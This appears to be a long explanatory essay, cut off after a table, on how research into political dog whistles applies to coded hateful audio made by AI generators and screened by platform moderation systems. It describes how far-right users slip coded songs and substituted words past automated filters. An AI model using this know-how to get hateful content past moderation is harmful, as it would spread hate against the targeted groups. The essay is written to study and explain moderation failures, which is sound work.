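# What dog-whistle research predicts about coded hate in AI-generated and AI-moderated audio

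## Dog whistles, hateful audio and automated moderation

A dog whistle is an expression or sound that has an ordinary meaning for most people and a second meaning for a particular group. A dance tune can become one. The German broadcaster DW reported in *Why Nazi slogans and xenophobia appeal to rich kids* (2024) that in May 2024 half a dozen young people at a club on the island of Sylt sang "Germany for the Germans, foreigners out" to the melody of the old party hit "L'amour toujours". Festival organisers across the country later banned the tune itself, which by then could evoke the slogan without anyone singing the words.

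Linguists, philosophers and political scientists have studied dog whistles mainly in politics, where people address other people. AI systems now generate songs and voices on request and help decide which ones stay online. Findings about human listeners may or may not apply to these systems. If the findings do apply, they should help predict when an AI system will produce coded hateful audio and when it will let such audio through.

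### One message, two audiences

The usual textual example is the word "cosmopolitan", which means worldly or well travelled to most people but "Jewish" to some antisemites. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) takes it from a 2019 speech in which the US senator Josh Hawley criticised a "cosmopolitan elite". Listeners who know a code are the in-group, and those who do not are the out-group. In the paper's reading, the out-group heard a complaint about worldly people, while others recognised an attack on Jews. Hawley never said "Jewish", so he had plausible deniability, meaning he could reject the accusation by claiming only the word's ordinary meaning.

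People can know a code without approving of it. A Jewish listener, for example, may know the coded meaning of "cosmopolitan" perfectly well. The word alone also doesn't prove that a speaker is using the code. In DW's article about Sylt, the local mayor protests that "Kampen is a cosmopolitan village", plainly using the word in its ordinary sense.

A code word stands in for a group or idea the speaker does not want to name openly. "Cosmopolitan" in antisemitic use is both a code word and a dog whistle, but a term can be one without the other. An invented word can serve as a code word, but its user has little deniability because the word has no ordinary meaning. Some dog whistles do not stand in for any group. Mendelsohn and colleagues mention "wonder-working power", a phrase that is not hateful but lets evangelical Christians recognize the speaker as one of them.

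Huether (2026), in *Sonic Contagion and the Typologies of Hate on TikTok*, a study of TikTok and neighbouring platforms, uses "sonic dog whistle" for music, speech or background noise that encodes bigotry for an in-group but seems neutral to everyone else. Users can easily deny the hateful meaning by claiming that it is only a song, as the communications researcher Marcus Bösch pointed out at a July 2026 seminar summarised in Paderborn University's *Marcus Bösch as a guest*. He added that the political meaning often emerges only from other videos, symbols and comments around a post. A single clip may therefore not contain enough information to determine its meaning.

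### Open hate, disguised spelling and hidden data

The singing on Sylt was open hate rather than a dog whistle. Anyone who knew the language could understand the words, and the people in the video faced criminal investigations for incitement to hatred. The tune becomes a dog whistle when it plays without the words. Geboers and Bösch (2025), in *Malicious earworms and useful memes*, found a clear case of this on TikTok, in a trend where users play the opening of a song and ask whether viewers know what comes next. Most people who join the trend use harmless songs, but some far-right accounts used the intro of a song whose lyrics call for killing people of Turkish descent. The clip contains a techno beat and no lyrics, so a program that searches it for hateful words will find none.

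A misspelt slur differs from a dog whistle because human readers recognise the word immediately, so it has no innocent meaning for the writer to claim. Such misspellings are a form of algospeak, altered wording that people use to avoid automated moderation, whether or not the content is hateful. The two categories overlap, because white supremacists have also replaced slurs with ordinary words to get past filters. These substitutes are algospeak because they are meant to evade moderation, but they are constructed like dog whistles, with a hateful meaning behind an innocent one.

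Data hidden in an audio file has less in common with a political dog whistle. Someone can hide text in a recording by making changes too small for any listener to hear, whatever group they belong to, and a program with the right key can extract it. Everyone can hear a political dog whistle, unlike the real whistle it is named after. An engineer can look for hidden data by examining the file, without knowing any politics, but the waveform of "L'amour toujours" doesn't show whether the song is being played at a wedding or a far-right party.

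### Generators and moderation systems

A generator is an AI system that makes songs, speech or text from a user's instructions. Hateful uses are already common. Geboers and Bösch describe a viral AI-generated German song about a white young woman in love with a criminal foreigner, which helped turn a youth subculture into a hostile caricature. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reports that neo-Nazi networks used voice-cloning tools to make English versions of Hitler's speeches, and the videos had drawn more than fifty million views by September 2024. Neither example is a clear-cut dog whistle, because any listener can understand the song's story and the speeches.

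Dog-whistle research concerns a narrower failure, in which a generator produces a clip with a second meaning that an in-group will recognise. The user may know the code and ask for it. But a model may also learn a coded phrase from its training text and produce it for a user who doesn't know the second meaning. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that dog whistles may end up in training text.

Sometimes AI-generated audio becomes hateful only through how someone uses it. Huether discusses an AI-generated video in which Donald Trump tosses a miniature Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, who is Jewish, into the air to Strauss's "Radetzky March". The video has no dialogue or overt symbols. Huether reads the pairing as antisemitic mockery, but she classes it as suggestion through mood rather than a dog whistle. A music generator asked for a cheerful march would have had no reason to refuse.

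A moderation system is the software and people that decide whether content may be made, posted or recommended. It fails on dog whistles when it misses the code. Since a change in late 2024, TikTok's rules have covered, at least on paper, messages that hate groups exchange "without appearing hateful, such as code words, symbols, or audio trends". Geboers and Bösch, who quote the rule, call it ambitious because coded language keeps changing.

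An uploaded clip usually passes through several checks, any of which can miss a coded message. Software computes an audio fingerprint, a compact description of the recording, and compares it with a bank of material that moderators have already banned. Speech recognition can transcribe speech and singing, and classifiers then score the transcript along with the caption and hashtags. Once the clip is online, users can report it. Human moderators review what the classifiers and users have flagged, and the uploader can appeal. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes much the same sequence, from database matching to appeal, in *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), and notes that automatic detection may come before or after publication. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) describes an audio bank, classifiers for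 clips that resemble or modify earlier violations, keyword lists that catch variants, and language processing for words that are hateful only in some contexts. TikTok has also started to use large language models.

Gatchalian (2025), in *How TikTok balances AI, human moderation to protect users*, reported that TikTok flagged 1.6 million videos a day and that its AI systems removed 85 percent of them without human review.

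### Counting misses and false alarms

Suppose users upload 1,000 clips, and 40 of them use a code. A moderation system flags 50 clips, and 30 of those are coded.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact coded uses: 30 out of 50, or 60 percent. Recall is the share of coded uses that the system finds: 30 out of 40, or 75 percent. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

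which here comes to 0.67. The harmonic mean stays low if either part is low. A system that flagged all 1,000 clips would have perfect recall and a precision of 4 percent, and the plain average of those would be a respectable-looking 52 percent. Its F1 score would be 0.08. The share of correct decisions is a worse guide still, because a system that flagged nothing at all would be right about 960 clips in 1,000.

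Flagging more clips generally raises recall and lowers precision, and Ofcom says every service has to choose between the two kinds of error. With dog whistles, the loss of precision can be large. Geboers and Bösch cite a sample of 36 accounts whose motorbike videos used a far-right sound. Only three were clearly fascist, and the other 33 were not clearly right-wing. A rule against the sound would have flagged all 36 accounts.

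Platforms' published figures are better evidence of precision than of recall. TikTok states that it restored fewer than 5 percent of the videos it removed between October and December 2025. This is some evidence about wrongful removals, though it may not count wrongly removed videos whose owners never appealed. TikTok also states that over 96 percent of the content its automated systems removed for rule violations in 2024 came down before anyone had viewed it. Both percentages are shares of removed content, so neither is evidence of how many coded clips went unnoticed.

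Researchers also have trouble measuring recall, because they need to know how many codes there were to find. When Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for examples of dog whistles, it produced 153 of the 340 in their glossary, a recall of 45 percent. But the glossary holds only codes that outsiders had already exposed. No one can compute recall for codes nobody has written about, though it would presumably be lower.

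### What a prediction has to get right

Dog-whistle research suggests, as a first guess, that a moderation system will detect only the ordinary meaning of a coded message, as an out-group listener would, and let the message through.

An early test on text partly fits the guess. Mendelsohn and colleagues took 237 hateful sentence templates and filled in the target group with its standard name, a slur or a dog whistle. They ran the resulting 7,665 sentences through Perspective API, a widely used Google program that scores text for toxicity. The sentences with dog whistles scored as less toxic than the others. But the sentences with slurs also scored lower, on average, than those with standard names, possibly because the program did not recognise some slurs as names for groups. Slurs have no innocent second meaning, so part of the program's weakness may have come from gaps in its vocabulary.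 A longer word list would fix those gaps but do little about words with two meanings. The program is also older than the large language models that platforms now use.

Causes are even harder to separate in audio. In August 2024, Geboers and Bösch collected TikTok posts that used either the wordless intro described above or a second song, whose audible lyrics describe killing immigrants. In early December, they checked which posts were still online.

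| Posts | What the audio contains | Still online |
|---|---|---|
| Intro with ambiguous images, no openly hateful text (65 posts) | Music only | 75% |
| Intro with openly hateful text (38 posts) | Music only | 53% |
| Second song, all posts | Openly hateful lyrics | 86% |
| Second song, posts with openly hateful text | Openly hateful lyrics | 59% |

If the code had protected the posts, those with the openly hateful song should have disappeared faster than those with the wordless intro, but they did not. Posts tended to disappear when their written text was hateful, whatever the sound. The numbers are small, and Geboers and Bösch could not tell whether TikTok or the users had taken a post down. Someone who predicted in August that the coded intro would survive would have been right, but the code was quite possibly not the reason it survived.

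An example from Huether also supports this. A TikTok user tried to type a phrase that certain online groups use as a racist signal, and the platform warned him about the comment. He had also spoken the phrase aloud in his video, and the video went up. TikTok evidently knew the code, since its text filter recognized the phrase, but its audio check still failed.

A fair test of the research would therefore check whether coded audio gets past a moderation system more often than openly hateful audio does, on the same platform and with the same kind of clip and similar captions. The prediction should also identify the innocent clips that the system will stop, because high recall is easy to predict for a filter that blocks a whole melody. It also needs a date, because a clip that passes one year may be blocked the next. Mendelsohn and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 may have known some codes only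 from articles that exposed them. If so, a model can learn a code from press coverage alone. A human outsider can read the same articles, but a model may have been trained on nearly all of them and still lack the surrounding videos and comments that show listeners how a particular clip is meant.

Generators raise a different difficulty, because the standard picture of a dog whistle assumes a speaker who knows both meanings and counts on the in-group to hear the second. When a model repeats a coded phrase for a user who does not recognise it, there is no such speaker. Dog-whistle research does cover people who pass a code along unawares, as most of those motorcyclists probably did, but somebody who knew the code had started the chain.

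## How one message is understood in two ways

Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether the second meaning of a dog whistle belongs to the word itself or whether listeners work it out from what they believe about the subject or the speaker. If it belongs to the word, anyone could look it up in a good enough dictionary, but listeners who work it out are using knowledge that no dictionary contains.

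### Overt and covert dog whistles

Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, first asks whether the target audience notices the message. With an overt dog whistle, it does. George W. Bush used one in his 2003 State of the Union address when he spoke of "wonder-working power" in the goodness and faith of the American people. Most listeners heard a platitude. Fundamentalist Christians, who use the phrase for the power of Christ, could hear either a religious claim or just a sign that Bush was one of them. When Saul presented her work in the US, some Christians in the audience accepted the religious reading, while others objected that it would make the sentence heretical.

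Bush also made a point of opposing *Dred Scott*, the 1857 Supreme Court decision that no black person could be a US citizen. This baffled outsiders, who assumed any modern politician would oppose the decision. But opponents of abortion often cite it, either as an example of a bad ruling that deserved to be overturned or to compare denying the personhood of slaves with denying that of fetuses. They could conclude that Bush wanted to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established a right to abortion. Saul's later article *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024) calls a message that is clear to insiders an "overt code" dog whistle.

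A covert dog whistle influences people who do not notice it. Saul's main example is a television advertisement supporting George H. W. Bush in the 1988 presidential election. It told the story of William Horton, a convicted murderer who attacked a couple while on leave from a Massachusetts prison. Bush's opponent, Michael Dukakis, was the state's governor. The narration never mentioned race, but the ad showed a photograph of Horton, who was black.

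Saul relies here on the political scientist Tali Mendelberg, who studied how the ad affected voters. The more voters saw of the ad, the more likely the racially resentful ones were to favour Bush. Resentful voters were more inclined to believe, for example, that black Americans face little discrimination and demand too much. The ad did not make voters more resentful, and the link between resentment and support for Bush weakened after the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called the ad racist. Saul argues that most white voters rejected open racism in themselves and others, so their resentment could affect their vote only while they did not notice it.

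Adding two words to a survey question can have a similar effect. In a 2005 survey experiment that Saul describes, Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley asked people whether they would rather spend money on prisons for "violent criminals" or on antipoverty programmes. The answers were unrelated to people's racial attitudes. When the phrase was "violent inner city criminals" instead, racial conservatives became more likely to choose prisons and racial liberals more likely to oppose them.

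Covert dog whistles can influence people who don't notice them, which doesn't fit the usual picture of an in-group that knows a code. Many of the voters whom the Horton ad influenced would presumably have denied hearing anything about race. A researcher who asks listeners what a message means will therefore find overt dog whistles more easily than covert ones. The terms are confusing because formal models use "covert signal" for something close to Saul's overt dog whistle, which its intended audience does notice.

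### Speakers who do not know the code

Saul also separates intentional from unintentional dog whistles. In an unintentional one, the speaker unwittingly uses words or images that would be a dog whistle if used on purpose, and they have the same effect. Saul imagines a debate in which a left-wing candidate hears her opponent condemn *Dred Scott*. She doesn't know why he brought it up, but she worries that silence will look like support for slavery. So she condemns it too, and opponents of abortion take her for an ally.

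The Horton ad is a real example. It first ran only briefly in a small area, but television news then replayed it repeatedly in stories about crime and negative campaigning. Many of the journalists had no racial purpose, yet they gave the ad most of its reach. Saul calls such repeats "amplifier" dog whistles.

Saul thinks the journalists should have paid attention to the effects of repeating the ad, though she does not hold them responsible for the original. She considers and rejects the view that the ad's makers were the real speakers and the journalists only relayed their message, because it excuses the people who say the words.

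A code also doesn't need an inventor. Colleagues suggested to Saul that sports commentators who call an athlete "crafty" signal that he is white, although nobody set out to manipulate the audience. A chain of unwitting speakers may therefore not lead back to anyone who planned the code. This possibility matters for AI models because they learn from many such speakers.

Public arguments about dog whistles often focus on what the speaker intended. In *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them*, Quaranto observes that critics of phrases such as "law and order" often infer a racist intention from the words alone. Quaranto adds that theorists had not adequately addressed whether dog whistling requires an intention. Whether it does depends partly on how the second meaning reaches the listener.

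### Meanings learned by repetition

In his 2015 book *How Propaganda Works*, the philosopher Jason Stanley argues that repetition can change what a word means. If news programmes keep showing pictures of urban black people when they mention "welfare", the word comes to convey that black people are lazy. Eventually, Stanley says, that message becomes part of the word's meaning.

Stanley classes the addition as not-at-issue content, information that a speaker takes for granted rather than puts forward for discussion. Someone who says "John stopped smoking" asserts that John does not smoke now and takes for granted that he used to. A listener who answers "No, he didn't" normally disputes only that he stopped. To dispute that he ever smoked, the listener has to interrupt and change the subject. Stanley's theory explains why people find it awkward to challenge a dog whistle.

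But Khoo (2017), in *Code words in political discourse*, points out that speakers cannot cancel not-at-issue content. For example, "John stopped smoking. He never smoked at all" is a contradiction. If "inner city" carried a racial message in the same way, it would be contradictory to say that food stamps help many inner-city families, most of whom are white. That sentence may be false, but it makes sense. Khoo also tries a hidden message about laziness and violence instead of race, and finds that a speaker can cancel that too.

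The linguist Elin McCready argues in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology* (2020) that nobody knows what a slur means without knowing that it is derogatory. But a person can know what "welfare" means without ever having encountered its racial association, and dog whistles depend on such people.

Saul objects that the effect of a word varies too much. She imagines a black speaker telling a left-wing black audience that his mother was on welfare while she earned the engineering degree that lifted the family out of poverty. It is hard to believe that this sentence conveys that black people are lazy. The Horton data also count against Stanley, since the ad made existing attitudes influence the vote and did not create new ones.

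Stanley could reply that his critics have not yet tried the right hidden message. Khoo's test also has a gap, because it depends on which sentences sound contradictory to his readers. He assumes that people who react to "inner city" with prejudice use the phrase with the same meaning as everyone else. This assumption seems reasonable, though Khoo says it needs more work.

Republicans had spent years associating wasteful government spending with racial minorities, and this repetition evidently affected how voters responded to the topic. Nicholas Valentino, Vincent Hutchings and Ismail White tested this in 2002 with a mock advertisement for George W. Bush that attacked such spending. Saul reports that racial resentment had little effect on people's choice of candidate if they had seen no political ad, but had more effect if they had seen one, even a version with neutral pictures such as the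 Statue of Liberty. The relationship disappeared when the pictures showed black families while the narrator praised hard-working people, although the narrator's words were the same in every version.

The words about spending had therefore acquired a racial association, but a few pictures could override it, which suggests that the association was probably not a fixed part of their meaning. Beaver and Stanley (2023) discuss a looser kind of link, which they call "associative resonance".

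### What listeners already believe

In Khoo's view, code words have only their ordinary meaning, not a coded one, and listeners draw a further conclusion from a belief they already hold. In Khoo's example from The Philosophers' Magazine, someone says that John went outside without an umbrella. A listener who believes that people without umbrellas get wet in the rain infers that John got wet, though the speaker never said so.

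The political version has the same steps:

1. A politician says that a food stamp programme will mainly benefit inner-city Americans.
2. A listener already believes that most people in the inner city are poor African Americans.
3. The listener infers that the programme will mainly benefit poor African Americans.

The politician may or may not want the listener to take the last step, and he might have no idea who lives in the inner city. Khoo can therefore easily explain unintentional dog whistles, because the listener supplies everything the speaker leaves out.

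Khoo applies the idea to a puzzling experiment White published in 2007. White gave people different versions of a news story in which a Democratic congressman defended food stamps as helping either African American, inner-city, poor or simply American families. Among white participants, racial prejudice became a significantly stronger predictor of opposition to food stamps only in the inner-city version. Prejudiced participants were more likely to oppose food stamps for "inner city" families than for families the story openly called African American.

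If the phrase simply meant "African American", it should not have had a stronger effect than the plain words. Khoo's explanation is that the phrase let people oppose the programme because of whom they thought it would help, while telling others, and perhaps themselves, that they were worried about the cost of helping the urban poor. So listeners can have plausible deniability as well as speakers.

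McCready objects that Khoo's theory makes the choice of words irrelevant. If a dog whistle's effect came only from listeners' beliefs about the thing it describes, any other description of that thing should have the same effect. But "downtown neighborhoods" does not work as a dog whistle the way "inner city" does, and "assistance to the poor" does not work like "welfare".

Khoo foresaw this problem and answers that people can hold different beliefs about the same thing depending on how they think of it. He borrows the example of Andy, who treats a London street as running east to west when he walks there and north to south when he arrives by train, although he knows it is one street. Similarly, people may believe that "inner cities" are mostly black but not think of this when they hear about "densely populated urban areas".

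The reply rescues the theory, but if beliefs come to mind only with certain words, anyone who wants to predict a dog whistle has to know which words call up which beliefs. That brings Khoo much closer to Stanley's idea that repetition attaches ideas to words, even if Khoo is right that these ideas are not part of the meaning.

Khoo also considers the possibility that the phrase triggers an association with race without listeners making any inference. He proposes ways to test this. The phrase should trigger an association even when someone only mentions it, for example to complain that other politicians use it to frighten voters, or when an experimenter flashes it on a screen too quickly for anyone to read. An inference should affect only opinions connected with the inner city. Khoo thought the existing evidence could not show which explanation was right.

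Mendelsohn and colleagues distinguish words such as "cosmopolitan", which rely on an existing stereotype about the target group, from substitutes whose connection with the group is arbitrary or based on sound. Someone who believes antisemitic stereotypes might guess the coded meaning of "cosmopolitan", but nobody can work out which group an arbitrary substitute stands for from its ordinary meaning. Khoo can still say that listeners use a belief about the word itself, but then they have to know the code already, which his theory does not require for "inner city".

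### Insinuation and deniability

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp's account of insinuation starts from the speaker's intentions. As Saul describes it, a speaker insinuates something when she communicates it without adding it to the conversation's record. She wants listeners to recognise her intention but is unwilling to admit it.

Camp treats Bush's *Dred Scott* remark as a paradigm case of insinuation, and Saul agrees that Camp's account fits it. The account does not fit the Horton ad, because the ad's makers did not want viewers to recognise their intention, and the ad became less effective once viewers did. Saul compares covert dog whistles to deception, which also usually fails when the audience recognises what the speaker is trying to do. Reporters who replay such an ad without realising its effect are not insinuating anything either.

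Saul suggests that listeners may recover an insinuated message by conversational implicature, which means working out what a speaker conveys without saying it by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative. The listener notices that opposing *Dred Scott* is irrelevant to the question Bush was answering, assumes that he must have some point, and concludes that he means abortion.

McCready replies that this reverses the two audiences. People who don't know the code find the remark irrelevant, so they should be the ones searching for a hidden message, yet they miss it. Opponents of abortion find the remark relevant, so they have no reason to search for one. This is a good objection to the implicature explanation, but Saul offers that as only one possibility. The other is that the remark works as an allusion, like the references to old films that parents notice in a children's cartoon.

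Whether a speaker intends a coded meaning matters in practice. In 2014 the Republican congressman Paul Ryan spoke of a "tailspin of culture" in "our inner cities", with generations of men not working. His colleague Barbara Lee replied that these were code words for what he really meant, "black". Ryan answered that his remarks had nothing to do with race.

Khoo thinks Lee made this answer easy by talking about what Ryan meant. He suggests she could instead have said that almost everyone would understand the comments to be about poor black neighbourhoods, whether Ryan wanted that or not. Ryan could not have refuted this by describing his intentions. People who write moderation rules can similarly base them on what an uploader means or on what listeners are likely to understand.

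### The speaker's persona

In *Signaling without Saying*, Henderson and McCready argue that dog whistles mainly carry social meaning, which is what a way of talking suggests about the speaker. The listener first infers a persona, the social identity that the speaker's words suggest.

McCready's lecture describes two types of dog whistle. A Type I dog whistle reveals the speaker's persona to some listeners but doesn't change the message. McCready classes Bush's phrase "wonder-working power" as Type I, on the view that it only identifies him as an evangelical. A Type II dog whistle also adds to the message. When Ryan said "inner cities", everyone understood him to mean a part of town, but some listeners recognised his persona and so understood him to mean African American neighbourhoods in particular.

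The inference can go wrong. In 2016 Jill Stein, the presidential candidate of the US Green Party, criticised medical testing by agencies "tied to big pharma". Opponents of vaccines often use that phrase, so people across the internet accused her of opposing vaccines, although she said she thought they worked.

McCready models this with two properties, a person's attitude to vaccines and her attitude to corporations, which combine into four personas. In the model, "big pharma" fits every persona except the one that favours both vaccines and corporations. A critic of corporations who supports vaccines, as Stein described herself, could therefore use the phrase naturally. McCready nevertheless says that Stein flagged herself as a vaccine denier. It is impossible to tell from the phrase alone whether her critics decoded a signal or misjudged her.

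*Dogwhistles as Identity-based interpretative variation* (Dénigot and Burnett, 2020) takes a related approach, modelling dog whistles as terms that listeners interpret differently depending on their community. McCready objects to one simple version of this idea, in which the in-group just speaks another dialect. If the coded meaning were what the word meant in that dialect, insiders would also use it among themselves, where they don't need a dog whistle. But some insiders do use such terms among themselves, as with "wonder-working power", which comes from a Christian hymn.

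The persona account avoids several of the earlier problems. It explains why "inner city" and "downtown" can have different effects, because different kinds of people may favour each one. It also allows the speaker to deny the second meaning, because that meaning is not a fixed part of the word.

White's experiment is harder to explain in this way. His congressman was a Democrat defending food stamps, so readers had little reason to see him as a racist speaking in code, yet the words "inner city" still activated their prejudices. For codes that rest on a widespread stereotype, Khoo is probably right that the speaker's identity matters less than what listeners believe. The persona matters more for phrases like "wonder-working power", or for an ordinary word that only a small group uses as a substitute for a slur.

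### The inference in numbers

McCready writes the inference from word to persona as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(p | m) ∝ P(p) × P(m | p)

Here *p* is the persona and *m* is the message. P(p) is the prior, or how likely the listener thought it was beforehand that the speaker held the persona. P(m | p) is the likelihood, which is how often the listener thinks people with that persona use the expression. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To turn the result into a probability, one divides it by the total for all personas. If speakers either hold the persona or do not, this gives

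P(p | m) = P(p) × P(m | p) / [P(p) × P(m | p) + P(not p) × P(m | not p)]

McCready extends a model by the linguist Heather Burnett that treated the link between expressions and personas as a fixed part of the language. In McCready's version, listeners can hold different beliefs about that link, so two people can hear the same word and reach different conclusions.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Anna is listening to a political podcast and thinks that 10 percent of its speakers hold a certain extremist persona. She knows that people with this persona use a particular term, and she estimates that they use it on 20 percent of occasions, compared with 1 percent for everyone else. Of 1,000 speakers, 100 would hold the persona and 20 of them would use the term, as would 9 of the other 900. So 20 of the 29 speakers who use the term hold the persona, and when Anna hears it, she raises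 her estimate that the speaker holds the persona from 10 percent to about 69 percent.

Ben also starts at 10 percent, but he has never heard of the code and thinks everyone uses the term equally often, so hearing it gives him no reason to change his estimate.

Clara knows the code as well as Anna does, but she is listening to a gardening programme, where she thinks only one speaker in 1,000 holds the persona. Of 100,000 such speakers, 100 would hold the persona, and 20 of those would use the term. Another 999 of the other 99,900 would use it too. Hearing the term therefore raises her estimate that the speaker holds the persona to only 20 in 1,019, or about 2 percent.

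| Listener | Estimate before | Use by people with the persona | Use by others | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 20% | 1% | 69% |
| Ben | 10% | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Clara | 0.1% | 20% | 1% | 2% |

Ben and Clara will both probably take the term at face value, but for different reasons. Ben doesn't know the code, and explaining it to him would bring him to Anna's conclusion. Clara knows the code but has no reason to suspect this speaker. With these likelihoods, a listener must think there is about a 5 percent chance that the speaker has the persona before hearing the term for it to make the persona more likely than not. To recognise a dog whistle, a listener therefore needs to know the code and something about who is speaking and where.

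Clara may be right to be cautious. If her estimates are right, 98 percent of the gardeners who use the term do not hold the persona. Even on Anna's podcast, 9 of the 29 speakers who use the term do not hold it. Some of those nine may intend only the ordinary meaning, and others may have picked up the phrase from people who knew the code, which would make their uses unintentional dog whistles.

A Type II dog whistle requires one more step, because even people with the persona sometimes use the term in its ordinary sense. Suppose they intend the coded meaning nine times out of ten, and other people never do. Anna would then put the chance of a coded meaning at about 62 percent, and Clara at a little under 2 percent.

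Suppose the speaker also displays a symbol that is 20 times as common among people with the persona as among others. If the symbol and the term are independent signs, Clara's estimate rises to about 29 percent. It should rise less if people usually copy the two together, because the symbol then adds little new information.

The setting affects the likelihoods as well as the prior. City planners presumably say "inner city" often, whatever they think about race. If Anna went to a meeting where people without the persona used her term on 10 percent of occasions rather than 1 percent, hearing it would raise her estimate only from 10 to 18 percent.

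## When codes succeed and how they wear out

A coded message doesn't reach every sympathiser. Ben, who had never heard of Anna's term, would have missed the message even if he had agreed with it. Plain speech reaches more sympathisers, so a code is the better choice only when speaking plainly would bring too much trouble from everyone else. Researchers use formal models of covert signalling to calculate that threshold.

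### Who receives each signal

Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath built the first such model in *The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (2018). It is about cooperation in general and applies to in-jokes as well as political dog whistles, since a joke that requires inside knowledge shows who has it. The players belong to one large group but differ in values and tastes. Any two are similar with probability *s*, and similar players work better together.

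In the model by Smaldino and colleagues, each player sends a signal about themselves. An overt signal reaches a fraction *R* of the group, and everyone who receives it learns whether the sender is like them. A covert signal reaches a smaller fraction *r* of similar people, and dissimilar people do not notice it. Receivers like people they know to be similar and dislike people they know to be dissimilar. If they have learned nothing about someone, "generous" receivers stay neutral, while "churlish" ones dislike the person.

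The players then pair up. Sometimes they can choose their partners, and players who like each other are more likely to pair up. Similar partners do well, while dissimilar partners earn nothing. At other times players have to work with whoever is there, like students whom a teacher pairs for a project. Similarity then doesn't affect the result, but a player earns less if their partner dislikes them, and mutual dislike can reduce earnings further.

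When people can choose their partners, open signals always do better, because they reach more people and sort them more accurately. When people can't choose, it matters more to avoid making enemies. Let α be the share of receivers who are churlish. Someone who signals openly makes enemies of the dissimilar people who receive the signal, R(1 − s), and of the churlish people who do not, α(1 − R). Someone who signals covertly makes enemies of all the churlish people except similar ones who noticed the code, which comes to α(1 − rs). The covert signal therefore makes fewer enemies if

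α(1 − rs) < R(1 − s) + α(1 − R)

which simplifies to

α < (1 − s) / (1 − (r/R)s)

In one of Smaldino and colleagues' examples, one person in ten is similar, and a code is a quarter as likely as an open signal to reach a similar person. The code then makes fewer enemies than the open signal unless more than about 92 percent of receivers are churlish. If nine people in ten were similar, that threshold would drop to about 13 percent, because an open signal would offend hardly anyone.

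The full model mixes both kinds of pairing and lets receivers' attitudes change along with the signals. Depending on the parameter values, covert signals take over, open signals take over, or the two coexist. Covert signals do best when people have little choice of company, similar people are rare, and being disliked does a lot of harm. If most people are similar, though, even a steep rise in that harm doesn't make covert signals worthwhile.

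A code also benefits when many of its intended receivers miss it. If people similar to the sender always noticed the code, a receiver who noticed nothing could conclude that the sender was different from them. When similar people often miss it, a receiver who notices nothing can't tell whether the sender is similar or different, and has more reason to stay neutral.

In the model, strategies that work better become more common without anyone having to calculate which ones those are, perhaps because people copy successful neighbours. A code can therefore spread without anyone planning it, as Saul's colleagues suspected had happened with "crafty" in sports commentary.

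Smaldino and Turner (2020), in *Covert signaling is an adaptive communication strategy in diverse populations*, add that "invisible" minorities should use covert signals more, because they seldom meet similar people by chance. They say their theory is relevant to hate speech, but the same reasoning applies to gay people and political dissidents who need to find each other safely. A moderator who discovers that a group uses codes has learned that its members fear exposure, as many harmless people do.

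The model has to be adapted somewhat to fit online hate, because a white supremacist has no wish to cooperate with the people he hates. But he may want to keep his account on a platform where they and the moderators can see his posts, which puts him in a position similar to the forced pairing. In a private chat where everyone agrees with him, he has little reason to use a code except habit or humour.

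### A test with tweets

Smaldino and colleagues assume that dissimilar people never notice a covert signal. van der Does, Galesic and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks*, used a simpler model without that assumption. A speaker addresses *n* people, and a share *d* of them belong to the out-group. Each like is worth *b* and each dislike costs *c*. An open message gets through to anyone with probability *R*, and a covert one gets through with probability r_I in the in-group and r_O in the out-group. Leaving out a constant that is the same for both, the expected payoffs are

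Open: R[(1 − d)nb − dnc]

Covert: r_I(1 − d)nb − r_O dnc

The covert message pays better when the dislikes it avoids are worth more than the likes it loses:

(R − r_O)dc > (R − r_I)(1 − d)b

van der Does and colleagues estimated from their own data that R was 0.8, r_I was 0.6 and r_O was 0.5. With an audience of ten, and one cent at stake for each like or dislike, the payoffs in cents are:

| Opponents in the audience | Open message | Covert message |
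|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 9 | −6.4 | −3.9 |

The covert message does better than the overt one once more than four of the ten listeners are opponents. If a dislike costs only half a cent, it takes six opponents. With nine, both messages lose money, so a speaker would do better by staying silent if that were an option.

To test this on people, van der Does and colleagues collected political tweets in the weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. They asked raters from each political camp to guess each author's politics and say how they felt about the tweet. If in-group and out-group raters reacted very differently, the researchers treated the tweet as more likely to be covert. This method can help researchers who don't know a code, because they can still see that the two groups disagree about what a message reveals.

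In the main experiment, 481 politically engaged Americans chose tweets to share with audiences of ten. When the number of listeners from the opposing political side rose from one to nine, participants shared an average of 0.73 more covert tweets per round (95 percent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.99), controlling for the total number of tweets they shared. The most common response to a hostile audience, however, was to share less. Participants shared about 5.4 fewer tweets altogether, mostly by dropping open ones.

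Doubling the cost of a dislike made no significant difference. Participants could lose at most 20 cents this way, so this is weak evidence about people who risk losing an account or a job. Still, the experiment supports only the half of the theory about who is listening. The participants also chose from tweets the researchers supplied, and may have been trying to earn money rather than express an identity.

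### Experiments on voters

The tweet experiment measured which messages people choose. Political scientists have more often studied what coded messages do to the people who hear them.

Bush's "wonder-working power" suits an experiment well, because a researcher can find out who knows the hymn it comes from. In a 2006 study, Pentecostals watched a video of a man posing as a congressional candidate. He gave a short speech adapted from Bush's, and its last sentence contained either the coded phrase, an openly religious one or no religion. A more general sample of Americans took part in a parallel study. The main analysis covered Pentecostals who knew the phrase and people in the general sample who did not. They rated their impression of the candidate from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive):

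| Audience | Coded phrase | Openly religious | No religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentecostals who knew the phrase | 3.94 | 3.73 | 3.47 |
| General sample, phrase unknown | 3.61 | 3.44 | 3.66 |

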